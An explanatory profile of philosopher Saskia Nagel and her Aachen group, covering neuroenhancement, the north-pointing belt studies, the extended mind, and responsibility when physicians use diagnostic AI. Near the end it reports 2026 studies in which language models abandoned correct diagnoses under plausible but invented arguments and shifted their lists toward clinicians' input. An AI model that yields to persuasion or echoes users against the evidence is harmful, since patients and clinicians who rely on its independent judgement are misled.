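# Saskia Nagel: career and work in neuroethics and the ethics of AI

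## Who is Saskia Nagel, and what does the Aachen group work on?

Saskia K. Nagel is a philosopher with a background in cognitive science who holds the chair of applied ethics at RWTH Aachen University, a technical university in western Germany. Her early work was on the ethics of neuroscience, especially neuroenhancement, the use of drugs or devices to improve the mental abilities of healthy people. Her later work, much of it written with Hendrik Kempt, Jan-Christoph Heilinger and Niël Conradie, is about who is responsible when people act with or through AI systems.

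Physicians now consult software that proposes diagnoses, and companies sell headphones and earbuds that read brain signals. When such a system contributes to a mistake, there may be no identifiable person at fault. Nagel and her co-authors hold that people must answer for the result, since software cannot, and they try to work out which people and under what rules. Kempt and Nagel have proposed that hospitals require a second physician to step in when a diagnostic AI contradicts the first.

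Nagel also advises public bodies. On 19 March 2026 she was one of seven experts at *Novel Neurotechnologies* (2026), an online public hearing held by the German Ethics Council, which advises Germany's government and parliament. The council wanted to know which non-medical uses of brain technology carry the greatest ethical, legal and social risks. Eva Winkler, the council member who chaired Nagel's session, said experts had argued intensively over the same issues ten years earlier, but the pace of the technology had now made them far more urgent.

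### Applied ethics, neuroethics and the responsibility gap

Applied ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with practical questions in particular fields, such as medicine, business or engineering. One such question is whether a hospital may use its patients' records to train software.

Neuroethics is the study of ethical questions that arise from neuroscience and from technologies that measure or change the brain. Its practitioners disagree about where the field ends. *Neuroethik* (Müller, Bittlinger, Brukamp and colleagues, 2018), a paper by eleven authors including Nagel, argued for a fairly wide definition. The definition includes ethical reflection on neuroscience and its applications, and on what brain research into morality means for ethics and law, but excludes the brain research itself. An imaging study of how people reach moral judgments is therefore not neuroethics, but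 the question of whether a criminal court should consider its results is.

A responsibility gap arises when an automated system contributes to a harm and no person can fairly be held responsible, or so it seems. Suppose a self-driving taxi mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard, and a cyclist runs into the back of it and breaks a wrist. Nobody seems to be the right person to blame. The passenger was only sitting there. The engineers never wrote a rule about shadows, because the system learned to recognise obstacles from data, and the taxi company had carried out every test the law requires.

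At the hearing, Nagel treated the responsibility gap as a special case of the more common diffusion of responsibility. In diffusion, so many people contribute to a system that no one can point to the single place where things went wrong. In a gap, no human is left whom anyone would hold responsible. According to the German Ethics Council's transcript, Nagel explained that people would then like to blame the technology, but a machine is not a moral agent and blaming it does not work.

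Her advice to the council was pragmatic. She said any regulation of AI-controlled neurotechnology should include a clear scheme of responsibility, showing which person made which decision at which point. This was her view in 2026, and she said it might change by 2030. She added that the scheme would work only if people actively take responsibility, in the moral rather than the legal sense, and admitted that institutions do not always welcome this idea.

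### From Osnabrück to Aachen

Nagel studied cognitive science, which draws on fields such as psychology, neuroscience, computer science and philosophy to study the mind. She focused on neuroscience, according to the biography in the hearing's programme, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Neue Neurotechnologien* (2026). Her author note for her first book lists philosophy as a second subject and Osnabrück, in north-western Germany, and Rutgers University, in New Jersey, as the places where she studied. She also did research at the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, and then worked as a researcher at Osnabrück's Institute of Cognitive Science. Her interests there included how the brain combines the different senses, how it adapts, and whether a device can extend perception, as well as philosophy of mind and ethics.

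Nagel's doctorate, in neuroethics, is also from Osnabrück. The publisher Mentis released the 2008 dissertation in 2010 as *Ethics and the neurosciences*, a 416-page book on monitoring and manipulating the brain.

She then moved to the University of Twente in Enschede, the Netherlands, where she was first an assistant professor. Open MIND's contributor page, *Saskia K. Nagel*, lists the post's subject as philosophy and cognitive science, while Interalia Magazine's *Archive of Author* lists it as philosophy and ethics of technology, which is closer to her later work. Twente's record of her activities goes back at least to 5 December 2014, when she spoke to a leadership meeting of the company Sievert AG about neuroscience and images of the human being (Nagel, 2014, *Neurowissenschaften und Menschenbilder*).

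Two publications from these years foreshadow her later work. In 2013 the American Academy of Neurology issued a position paper on enhancing children's brains that she wrote with five co-authors. With Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, she wrote *Embedded beings*, an essay on how people have blended their minds with their devices. This blending requires no direct intervention in the brain and can happen through a phone.

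Nagel was still in Twente's philosophy department when the *Neuroethik* paper appeared in March 2018. After moving to Aachen, she initially held posts at both universities. An author note for the volume *Shaping Children* at Akademibokhandeln, a Swedish bookseller, lists her as professor of applied ethics and ethics of technology at RWTH Aachen and associate professor of philosophy and ethics of technology at Twente.

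### The chair

In German universities a chair (*Lehrstuhl*) is a full professorship with its own staff. An older RWTH Aachen directory page, *Lehr- und Forschungsgebiet Angewandte Ethik*, lists Nagel's unit as a "teaching and research area", a form of professorship that ranks below a chair. The unit's full name at the time also specified a focus on the ethics of technology and the environment. The university has since made the unit a chair and shortened its name to applied ethics, but technology remains its main subject.

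The chair belongs to the university's Institute for Philosophy and Interdisciplinary Studies. Nagel also sits on two steering committees, one for information and communication technology and the other for medical science and technology, according to her RWTH Aachen directory entry, *Prof. Dr. Saskia Nagel*. Both fields are "profile areas", the groupings through which the university coordinates research across its faculties. These seats fit what Nagel called her credo at the hearing, that ethical questions should enter a discussion as early as possible. An ethicist who first sees a diagnostic system after a hospital has bought it can recommend rules for its use, but has little say in what the engineers build.

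### The people

The current staff page of RWTH Aachen's *Lehrstuhl für Angewandte Ethik* lists four researchers under Nagel: Camilla Colombo, Niël Conradie, Hendrik Kempt and Jakob Ohlhorst. It does not list Jan-Christoph Heilinger, one of Nagel's regular co-authors.

Kempt is a postdoctoral researcher who specialises in the ethics of technology and AI, robot ethics and the moral status of artificial systems. An author note for Kempt's *Chatbots and the Domestication of AI* lists earlier visiting scholar positions at the University of Southern California and Brown University, and an edited book on philosophy and the television contest *RuPaul's Drag Race*.

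The chatbot book, which came out in a new edition in 2025, starts from the observation that children readily treat a robot with the respect they show real animals. Kempt takes a relational approach, in which a chatbot's social status depends on the relationships people have with it. He does not attribute the children's respect to people mistaking machines for humans, or look for a mind inside the machine. Domestication is the precedent, because people long ago widened their idea of social life to include animals. On this view, many of the puzzles about "robot rights" become less pressing, according to the chapter summaries on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. A critic might reply that relationships can rest on illusion, and that a user's attachment to a chatbot does not determine what people owe it.

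Kempt's other recent book, *(Un)explainable Technology* (2024), bears more directly on responsibility. Many AI systems are "black boxes", meaning that no one can fully explain how they arrive at a result. Kempt rejects, on theoretical and practical grounds, the common view that the people affected have a right to an explanation, and replaces it with a "claim to expertise", which entitles people to have experts work on their behalf. Few patients, for example, could follow the physics of a brain scan, so most already rely on a radiologist. After examining medical diagnostics, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, recommendation algorithms and generative AI, Kempt concludes that none of these has to become more explainable for its use to be ethical. Audits, certified risk levels or greater transparency can be enough. The weak point in this argument is that a radiologist understands the scanner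 far better than anyone understands a large neural network, so an expert on such a network may be able to vouch for little more than its record.

In *Towards a Conversational Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024), Nagel, Kempt and Lavie propose appropriateness as a positive standard for chatbots. Developers mostly aim for safety, which means stopping chatbots from producing harmful sentences. The three consider this goal too limited, both as philosophy and as a guide to building the systems. For example, a cheerful list of funeral caterers would harm no one, but it would be a poor reply to somebody who had just written that a parent was dying.

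Conradie's papers with Nagel are about responsibility and trust. In one from 2024, they consider whether it makes sense to call an AI system trustworthy or responsible. Nagel based her advice to the Ethics Council about taking responsibility on another, from 2025.

### Hospitals, factories and teenagers

The group does much of its work in larger teams with engineers, physicians or social scientists. Medicine is the most developed field. Besides the philosophical papers with Kempt and Heilinger, Nagel published a survey and interview study of physicians' attitudes to AI with Heinrichs, Kies and Kiessling in 2025. The chair's publications also include a clinical contribution to a cardiology meeting in Munich in February 2026. The team studied whether a decision support system, software that proposes a diagnosis or treatment to the physician who makes the decision, affected how closely clinicians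 kept to guidelines before, during and after operations other than heart surgery. The ethical arguments depend on such results, because a duty to consult the software, or to justify departing from it, makes sense only if its advice improves care.

In manufacturing, members of the chair contributed to a paper on human agency and autonomy in work with robots, for a 2024 ergonomics congress in South Korea. The paper uses the term "Industry 5.0", which policymakers apply to production that values workers' well-being as well as efficiency. Nagel had already worked with engineers on related subjects. A computer-science index of her papers, *Saskia K. Nagel*, includes a 2022 paper on "human digital shadows", data models of the people in a networked factory, and a 2023 paper on sustainability in such production. Data about workers raise much the same ethical problem that Nagel described to the Ethics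 Council for headsets that track attention. A device that warns an excavator driver of fatigue protects the driver, but an employer could also use its readings for surveillance.

Another project, SoPrivAdo, studies adolescents' decisions about their privacy. Its full German title presents social influence as both an opportunity and a risk. Friends may lead a teenager to give away personal data or to protect it. The topic is linked to Nagel's older work on children. She told the council that childhood and adolescence are sensitive phases in which autonomy and identity take shape, so they require more care over consent and stronger protection from manipulation. She saw no need to start from scratch, because the debate about social media has already addressed many of the same questions.

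### Recent work on relationships with machines

The chair's 2026 publications shift further from single decisions towards lasting relationships between people and technology. One article offers a model of the kinds of vulnerability that matter for AI. *Relatedness-technologies and the availability trap* is about technologies meant to make people feel connected to one another. A book chapter on friendship between humans and AI is subtitled *An Optimistic Account*, so the group evidently does not see such attachments as necessarily dangerous. Another article discusses "relational autonomy", the idea that a person's capacity for self-determination depends on relationships with others. The list also includes work unrelated to machines, namely a psychological study of coordination games and a review of a book on rational choice.

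Nagel has described a similar shift in her own thinking. She told the council that until recently she preferred to see technology as a tool that an autonomous person handles. She expects this view to become less and less fitting with AI, and in the near future she would rather speak of human-machine hybrid systems. In the accompanying slides, *Neurotechnologien und ihre ethischen Herausforderungen für zwischenmenschliche und Mensch-Technik-Beziehungen* (2026), she describes the boundary between human and machine as increasingly permeable, but keeps the German abbreviation for AI in quotation marks throughout.

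The change makes her question about responsibility harder. A person who uses a tool such as a hammer is usually responsible for what it does. If an implant reads a person's brain signals, infers an intention and acts on it, the user may not be able to tell afterwards how much the device contributed to the action. An inquiry after the event might therefore have very little evidence, which makes it easier to understand why Nagel demands that someone take responsibility in advance.

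## What did Nagel argue about changing and monitoring the brain?

Before she turned to ethics, Nagel did laboratory research. At Osnabrück, before her doctorate, she worked on a belt that constantly signals which way is north, to find out whether adults can acquire a new sense. In her later writing, she considers people who live with such devices or take drugs that act directly on the brain. She examines how freely they choose, what others come to expect of them, and who can influence them.

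### The belt that points north

The belt experiment tested a theory of perception that the psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë put forward in 2001. They argued that perceiving is a skill. People see because they have learned how the light reaching their eyes changes as they move, and they hear because they have learned the different way that sound changes. O'Regan and Noë call these regular links between movement and sensation "sensorimotor contingencies". If they are right, a device that adds a new link of this kind should give its user a new kind of perception after enough practice.

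Earlier experiments had tried to replace a lost sense. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues turned camera images into patterns of vibration on the backs of blind people. Trained users soon stopped noticing the vibration itself if they could actively explore their surroundings. The Osnabrück team wanted instead to add information for which humans have no known sense organ.

For *Beyond sensory substitution* (2005), Nagel, Carl and colleagues gave a few adults a belt with an electronic compass and a ring of vibrating elements. Only the element closest to north vibrated, because several at once irritated the wearers. Someone facing north felt the vibration at the front, and when they turned left, it moved towards the right hip. The participants wore the belt during all their waking hours for six weeks.

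The team distinguished four degrees to which a wearer might absorb the signal. *Sensory augmentation for the blind* (2012), a later paper that Nagel co-wrote, explains them:

- **Weak integration:** the signal helps with some tasks, though the wearer may have to pay attention to it.
- **Sub-cognitive integration:** the signal helps without attention, much as a literate adult reads a word without trying.
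- **Strong integration:** the wearer cannot ignore the signal, so a false one distorts other perceptions, as when a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet.
- **New modality:** the wearer has a new quality of experience, which may be hard to describe to anyone who has not had it.

The 2005 results gave some support to all four. Wearers did better at navigation tasks with the belt, and their performance became erratic when its signal conflicted with their other senses. The signal also affected nystagmus, the involuntary flicking of the eyes when a person spins round. This was the most striking behavioural result, since people do not produce the reflex by thinking about north. Half of the wearers reported that their sensory experience had changed in quality, but this is weak evidence because the group was small and the wearers were describing their own experience.

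The 2012 study tested the belt on one 48-year-old man who had been blind for fifteen years. He wore it for about eight hours a day over six weeks. His ability to point to landmarks improved as soon as he had the signal, but his ability to find his way back to a starting point while distracted improved only after training. He also felt safer in unfamiliar places. He was already a skilled navigator who used the warmth of the sun to keep his bearings, so other blind people might benefit more or less than he did.

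Nagel also co-authored a later, larger study, *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016), which compared nine belt wearers with five people who trained outdoors for the same time without a belt. Over seven weeks, the wearers increasingly reported a changed perception of space, and the others did not. One wearer wrote that space was "getting wider and deeper". But the belt brought no significant improvement when participants had to walk a winding path and then return to the start. The comparison is also flawed because the control group had no belt, not even one that vibrated at random, so the wearers had far more reason to expect a new experience.

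The sharpest criticism comes from people sympathetic to the theory, including O'Regan. Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues (2022), in *Can perception be extended to a "feel of north"?*, call the belt results mixed. They accept that such devices give people new skills, but a skill need not be a perception, since a hiker can learn to read a compass quickly without perceiving north. They argue that real perception is automatic, so they tested for automatic responses to their own device, which conveys north through sound. After five days of training, participants found it easy to use but did not respond automatically. The training was much shorter than the six weeks used with the belt, so this result does not refute the belt studies.

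Sound may suit the purpose better than vibration. Schumann and O'Regan (2017), in *Sensory augmentation*, seated blindfolded people on a motorised chair and played them the sound of a waterfall that seemed to come from the north. During training, the sound made each half-turn seem like either a quarter-turn or a full one. Afterwards, with the sound switched off, they misjudged how far the chair had turned, erring in the direction of the false signal. An error that persists without the device is better evidence of changed perception than a diary entry. Schumann and O'Regan add that König and colleagues had not been able to show such low-level effects with vibration.

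The belt has still proved useful. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (2023) found in a virtual-reality test that it improved people's knowledge of directions and of the layout of a place. This usefulness matters more for Nagel's ethics than the dispute about a sixth sense. A device can become part of how a person finds their way without being implanted, and some wearers came to trust the belt enough to feel more secure.

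### More choice as a burden

Nagel's two publications of 2010, both on Open MIND's list of her work, focus on how neuroscience affects people rather than on what it can do. *Ethics and the neurosciences* is subtitled *Ethical and social consequences of neuroscientific progress*. The social consequences matter because a drug that sharpens concentration acts on one brain but also changes a classroom or office in which some people take it.

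The other publication, the article *Too much of a good thing?*, concerns what Nagel calls the burden of self-determination. Supporters of enhancement often argue that it gives people more control over their lives. Nagel worries that this control can weigh on them. Before a stimulant was available, a student who was tired at midnight went to bed. Once classmates use it, going to bed becomes a decision that the student may have to defend to parents, or to themselves, after a poor mark. This burden does not justify a ban, since choosing a career is also a burden and few people would want the state to choose for them. But it does count against the assumption that an extra option can never leave anyone worse off.

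### Why children are a special case

Children cannot yet carry that burden, and other people usually make the choice for them. Graf, Nagel and colleagues wrote *Pediatric neuroenhancement* (2013) for physicians whom parents or teenagers ask for such drugs. The paper appeared in *Neurology*, and three American professional societies backed it. Diagnoses of attention-deficit disorder and prescriptions of stimulants had been rising, which gave healthy young people more chances to get somebody else's pills.

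The paper's answer depends on how far a young patient's autonomy has developed. Graf and colleagues hold that enhancement is not justifiable for children and adolescents who have no neurological disorder and are not yet legally or developmentally able to decide for themselves. For nearly autonomous adolescents, they accept that the physician's duty to protect is weaker, but they still advise against prescribing. They fear pressure from parents and schools, unfairness between pupils, and damage to the profession's integrity. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the advice, a physician should evaluate the patient before prescribing anything, avoid unnecessary treatment, and put the child's interests before a parent's request.

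Much of the argument concerns developing autonomy. Children and adolescents are still working out who they are and learning to make decisions, and a drug taken in those years may affect that process. A nine-year-old who dislikes the effect of a stimulant has much less of a settled earlier self to compare it with than an adult does.

Defenders of enhancement for the young reply that attention-deficit disorder does not differ in any relevant way from other disadvantages that a stimulant might ease, so requiring a diagnosis is arbitrary. They also argue that the diversion of pills is a reason to let physicians prescribe openly, because fewer teenagers would then take drugs without supervision and researchers could study the effects. The second argument is stronger, but it needs evidence that open prescribing would replace the illicit supply rather than add to it. The position paper's case is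 weakest for older adolescents. In an overview for the OECD, Sebastian Sattler lists among the arguments for enhancement drugs that mature adolescents should be free to decide about them. Anyone who accepts that seventeen-year-olds are nearly autonomous needs a further reason to deny them the drugs, and the reasons in the paper mostly concern the surrounding society and the medical profession.

In 2019 Nagel edited *Shaping Children*, a volume that examines the same problem across several countries and disciplines and raises practical questions for parents, schools and policymakers. Its opening part is about the special value of childhood, and contributors discuss the pursuit of normality and whether to enhance children's self-control. One chapter, *Pediatric Neuro-enhancement, Best Interest, and Autonomy* (2019), describes a "normative reversal" between adults and children. Others need a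 good reason to override an adult's preference, because they must respect the adult's autonomy. With a child, the best-interest standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to enhance.

### From the brain to the phone

The phrase "nearly autonomous" makes sense only if autonomy comes in degrees, and Nagel treats it that way in adults too. In *Autonomy support to foster individuals' flourishing* (2013), a commentary with Peter Reiner, and in a 2015 article on trust in health care, she argued that other people can strengthen a person's ability to decide. A frightened patient who talks a diagnosis over with a trusted nurse may choose more autonomously than one left alone with a leaflet. An outside influence should therefore be judged by whether it leaves the person better or worse able to act on their own reasons.

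This view fits ordinary life better than a strict division between people who are autonomous and people who are not, but it is harder to turn into rules. People either sign a consent form or decline, and they gain many of their legal rights at a fixed age.

It also explains why Nagel's interest could move from drugs to software. If the test is the effect on a person's ability to decide, it makes little difference whether a drug or a piece of software has that effect. Reiner and Nagel developed the point in *Technologies of the Extended Mind* (2017). They took the idea of an extended mind from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes everything in a notebook and consults it as readily as others consult their memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

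Reiner and Nagel consider an algorithm a technology of the extended mind only if it interacts with the brain so smoothly that the user experiences it as part of their own mind. When a driver new to a city checks a navigation app against the street signs, the app is a tool. Months later, when the same driver follows the app's directions without thinking, it has become a technology of the extended mind, even if the software has not changed.

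On this account, interfering with the app comes closer to interfering with the driver's thinking. If the company began to route drivers past shops that pay for the traffic, a newcomer might notice the detour, but a driver who has stopped checking probably would not. The north belt also shows how much power lies with whoever controls the settings of a trusted device. In the virtual-reality test, the experimenters used a phone app to reset the belt so that it pointed to an invented north, though they did so openly and for a good reason.

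Philosophers such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the theory that tools can be part of the mind. They argue that a notebook can be closely coupled to a mind without being part of it, just as a walking stick is not part of a leg. Much of Nagel and Reiner's ethical concern still holds, because it is wrong for an app to steer people without their noticing, even if the app is only a tool. The objection does more to weaken the claim that a phone deserves the same protection as a brain. Without the theory, defenders of that claim would have to rely on ordinary privacy, which already covers diaries and letters.

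### New norms at the Ethics Council

At the German Ethics Council's 2026 hearing, Nagel applied these concerns to brain technology for healthy people. Her central claim about enhancement was that it sets new norms as well as changing individual abilities. Many users want to rise above the norm. If enough of them succeed, a once exceptional ability becomes the expected standard, and people who have not changed fall below it. She asked who should decide "what sort of people should there be", the title of a 1984 book by the philosopher Jonathan Glover.

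The British philosopher John Harris gives the best-known defence of the opposite view in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007). He holds that an enhancement is by definition good for the person who has it, and that a free society must leave such choices to individuals unless someone can show serious harm to others. He considers what is normal morally irrelevant, and points out that people already enhance themselves with spectacles and vaccines.

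Harris is right that a shifting norm is not bad in itself. Reading was once a rare skill, and hardly anyone regrets that employers now expect it. But Nagel's claim concerns people who did not choose the change, and an appeal to individual choice does not help them. The two positions differ over the kind of benefit at stake. A vaccine also protects people who don't take it, whereas a pill that only improves its user's rank stops helping once everyone takes it, and they all still have the side effects. Each technology therefore needs its own assessment, and Nagel's argument is strongest where people compete for a fixed number of places. Her argument also assumes that the products work, or that enough people believe they do. Sattler lists unknown efficacy among the arguments against enhancement drugs, but even an ineffective drug could create pressure to take it if people believed it worked.

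New norms can also change what counts as an illness. Nagel warned the council of medicalisation, in which people come to see a natural process as needing treatment. One route is "condition branding", where medical categories are changed to fit the technology on sale. For instance, a company that sells a memory headset would benefit from a medical name for the ordinary forgetfulness of sixty-year-olds. People who decline treatment may then face stigma. Nagel also saw a danger that a focus on devices would hide the social causes of a problem. For example, an exhausted nurse may need a shorter shift more than a headband that trains concentration.

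On manipulation, she raised the question of how to tell subtle influence from legitimate help with one's own behaviour, but gave the council no formula for answering it. For example, a headset that suggests a break when its wearer tires could be either, depending on who set it up and whether the wearer understands how it works. She wanted to protect individual freedom without losing the technology's help. She also wanted extra protection for children from neural tracking and neuromarketing (the use of brain data to sell things).

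The same problems arise at work, where employers have more power than workers. Besides surveillance, Nagel saw a risk that tools for managing stress would end up pressuring workers to optimise themselves, and that devices, and even their updates, would change what employers expect. She also listed chilling effects, where people hold back because someone may be watching, and "neuro-ableism", or discrimination against people whose brains work differently. For example, an attention monitor tuned to the average brain could mark a capable worker with attention-deficit disorder as idle. Nagel therefore asked what work should be like before asking which devices to use.

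Nagel's remedies for diffused responsibility, a clear scheme of who decides what and people willing to take responsibility, are easiest to apply in such a workplace. Before introducing the headsets, the firm would name who chose the threshold for "inattentive", who may see the readings, and who is responsible if a supervisor dismisses someone because of them. Nagel added that transparency, considered consent and the protection of vulnerable groups all presuppose participation. The workers who are to wear the device would therefore need a say in whether the firm uses it, a condition employers may find harder to accept.

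## Who should decide when a physician and a diagnostic AI disagree?

Hospitals already make one physician responsible for each diagnosis. That physician proposes it, settles on the final version and usually bears the legal liability, even after asking colleagues for advice. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) ask whether this arrangement still works when the advice comes from a decision support system that produces its own diagnosis. The difficult cases arise when that diagnosis contradicts the physician's, and the physician can neither argue with the system nor safely ignore it. Other ethicists soon replied to the paper.

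### What a second opinion is for

Kempt and Nagel sort second opinions by what prompts them. A patient may doubt a diagnosis and go to another doctor, or an unsure physician may ask a colleague, often informally. In other cases, the type of illness triggers a second opinion automatically. Breast cancer screening in Germany, for example, requires one because physicians often differ over the images, and both a false alarm and a missed tumour can do serious harm.

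Whatever the reason for seeking a second opinion, the second physician owes the case as much care as if it were their own. The two physicians are then peers, equally competent and with the same evidence. Kempt and Nagel adopt the "equal weight" view, on which each peer should take the other's opinion as seriously as their own and become less confident when the two differ. The physicians can then exchange reasons. One may point out a shadow that the other overlooked, or they may agree to order another test. A physician in charge who still rejects the colleague's diagnosis has to justify doing so.

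Critics doubt that physicians who request a second opinion exchange reasons in this way, since some may only want reassurance. Kempt and Nagel admit that informal second opinions are hard to tell apart from ordinary consultation. But their argument requires only that the physician could ask the colleague for reasons and get them, not that the two debate every time. The doubt has more force in a department where juniors simply defer to seniors, because a conversation there may involve no more exchange of reasons than reading a machine's output.

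### Why software does not qualify as a peer

Kempt and Nagel focus on decision support systems that reach a complete diagnosis, rather than the many that only supply information or solve part of a problem. They expect such systems to equal or outperform the average physician soon. But they object that these systems cannot give reasons, because the systems find correlations in their training data rather than causes.

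Some tools make the output easier to interpret by listing the features that most influenced it. On a mammogram, one might highlight a cluster of white specks. Kempt and Nagel accept that this comes close to giving a reason. But the physician still has to infer cancer from the specks using their own assumptions, whereas a colleague could explain that inference and defend it. Interpretable output therefore gives the physician more evidence to weigh but does not provide an independent check on their thinking.

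The physician also cannot settle the disagreement by reasoning with the software. Adjusting its settings until it gives a sensible answer would only make it repeat the physician's own view. Two colleagues would share the burden of justifying their views, but here the physician bears it alone. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst when an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it means reassuring the patient, documenting the decision and justifying why no biopsy was done.

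Clinicians disagree about how much authority diagnostic AI has. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting melanoma, some clinicians compared an AI second opinion to one from a more expert colleague, and others to one from a peer or a less expert colleague.

Language models have since complicated the claim that a machine cannot respond to reasons. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had simulated clinicians of different ranks argue with three models over 308 exam-style cases. When GPT-4o started with a wrong answer, a "medical student" who gave the right one with a sound explanation got it to switch in 58% of cases, while a "specialist" who gave the right answer without an explanation succeeded in only 36%. The explanation therefore mattered more than rank.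 But when the simulated clinicians supported a wrong answer with a plausible but invented explanation, the models abandoned about 30% of their correct decisions. Human physicians also fall for plausible arguments, so the figure would be more informative with a human rate for comparison. Still, a peer has to be able to tell a good argument from a bad one, and these models often could not.

### The rule of disagreement

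Kempt and Nagel want hospitals to keep the software's speed and accuracy, so they propose the rule of disagreement. The physician makes a diagnosis first, and the software then produces its own. The physician may proceed if the two match, but must get a second opinion from another physician if they conflict.

Kempt and Nagel defend the rule with an analogy. A physician consults a colleague with an excellent record, who gives a different diagnosis but dies before the two can discuss it. They argue that the physician may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. The same applies to an AI system, which can never bear responsibility for its diagnosis.

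The analogy explains why a good record cannot replace a discussion. The colleague's inability to take responsibility is less clearly the obstacle, because the physician could look at the scans again, see that the colleague was right, and take responsibility for the new diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel would presumably allow this, since the physician would then have their own reasons.

Kempt and Nagel argue that a diagnostic system's track record can decide a disagreement in favour of one side but cannot resolve it, because it does not explain the particular patient's symptoms. They are responding to the argument that doctors, who already prescribe approved drugs without knowing exactly how they work, should also follow a certified system that is right more often than they are. They add that if physicians merely deferred to the software, nobody could answer for a mistake.

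This reply protects responsibility, but a patient might prefer the diagnosis that is more likely to be right. Suppose the software were right in 70 of every 100 disagreements. A second physician with the same training and blind spots as the first might side with the first in most of them, and the hospital would then fail to correct many errors the software had caught. Kempt and Nagel's paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this would happen.

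Kempt and Nagel accept that software that comes in only after a physician cannot relieve a shortage of physicians, so they exempt places with no doctors, where the need for any diagnosis outweighs the concern about responsibility. They also foresee that physicians may run the software first and then work backwards to a matching diagnosis. To prevent this, they suggest in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a summary for the journal's blog, systems that only react to a diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics. Luxton (2022) notes in *AI decision-support* that the human consultation is really a third opinion and that the rule keeps a physician in charge throughout.

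### Three patients and the right to be wrong

Some conflicts between a physician and the software don't call for a debate. In a companion paper, *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (2022), Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel distinguish mistakes by the physician and malfunctions of the software from disagreements in which neither has made an identifiable error. They imagine a physician who uses a decision support system to detect breast cancer in three patients.

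In the first case, the physician plans a first-time treatment after copying down the wrong information about earlier cancer treatment. The software correctly refers to the earlier treatment, so the physician's mistake causes the conflict. In the second, the software malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints. In the third, the physician sees no cancer but the software finds early-stage cancer. The physician can understand how the software reached this result and is not certain enough to reject it. Only the third case is a meaningful disagreement in the paper's sense.

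A meaningful disagreement therefore requires that physicians recognise the limits of their own knowledge and can see the software's result as a reasonable assessment of the evidence. If they cannot, they are no more disagreeing with the software than they would be with a parrot. This condition is looser than the one in the paper on second opinions, where interpretable output was not enough to make the software a peer. Interpretable output is enough here for a disagreement worth taking seriously, although the software is still neither a peer nor an agent.

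The scheme has a practical weakness because errors are often discovered only later. On the day of the scan, the third patient's physician may be unable to tell an early tumour from a malfunction. The categories may therefore be more useful to a later inquiry than to the physician who has to decide.

Kempt and colleagues worry that some physicians who feel tested by the software may stop proposing rare diagnoses, because being wrong against a machine has worse consequences for them. Others may wait for the software's answer and agree with it. To protect independent judgement, Kempt and colleagues defend a physician's "prerogative to be wrong". The physician may decide against the software, even if it later turns out to be right, but must consider its diagnosis and give reasons for rejecting it. The paper bases this duty on the physician's moral responsibility, not on any superior knowledge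 in the machine.

They also separate responsibility from blame. If a physician and the software agree on a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and neither has made an identifiable error, the physician remains responsible for it but deserves less blame than a colleague who made the same misdiagnosis without consulting the software. This seems fair in a single case, but as a general policy it gives physicians who know that agreement will reduce their blame one more motive to agree with the software.

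The prerogative is hard to reconcile with the rule of disagreement. In their blog summary, Kempt and Nagel describe the additional human opinion as breaking the tie. If the second physician literally does so, the first can be outvoted and has no prerogative left. The two ideas are compatible if the rule requires the first physician to consult a colleague and respond to the colleague's reasons, while the prerogative allows the first physician to keep the original diagnosis afterward. This reading fits Kempt and Nagel's view that the physician in charge settles the final diagnosis. However, the rule would then no longer guarantee that two physicians have confirmed the result, which they claim as an advantage, because the first could persist even if the second sided with the software.

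### When the physician and the software agree

The rule requires a second physician when the two diagnoses conflict, but nothing further when they match. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. Two physicians can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they find this out only by discussing it. A physician cannot have that discussion with opaque software, and so cannot know whether a match confirms the diagnosis. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if conflicts require a second physician, agreements do too, and the expected gain in efficiency disappears.

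Suppose a hospital runs the software on 1,000 cases and it contradicts the physician in 100 of them. Kempt and Nagel's rule would send those 100 cases to a second physician, while Jongsma and Sand's view would send up to 1,000. Whether the rule reduces the number of second opinions also depends on current practice. If two physicians now read every case, as in German breast screening, the rule would eliminate 900 second readings. If physicians now seek a second opinion in only 50 cases, it would double that number.

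Kempt and Nagel could answer that when two diagnoses are incompatible, at least one must be wrong, whereas agreement between two independent sources makes an error less likely. A hospital with few specialists therefore has good reason to have them review the 100 conflicts. But this answer relies on what is true on average, and Kempt and Nagel do not accept averages as grounds for deciding an individual case when the software disagrees. They would need to explain why a good track record is enough to confirm a diagnosis but not to overturn one.

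The answer also assumes that the software's opinion is independent of the physician's. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 variants of eight language models on 61 published case records. Each model listed possible diagnoses first on its own, then again after seeing an expert clinician's assessment, with instructions to do its own analysis. The share of runs in which at least three of the model's diagnoses matched the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Some of that rise reflects better answers, since the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. But when the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points.

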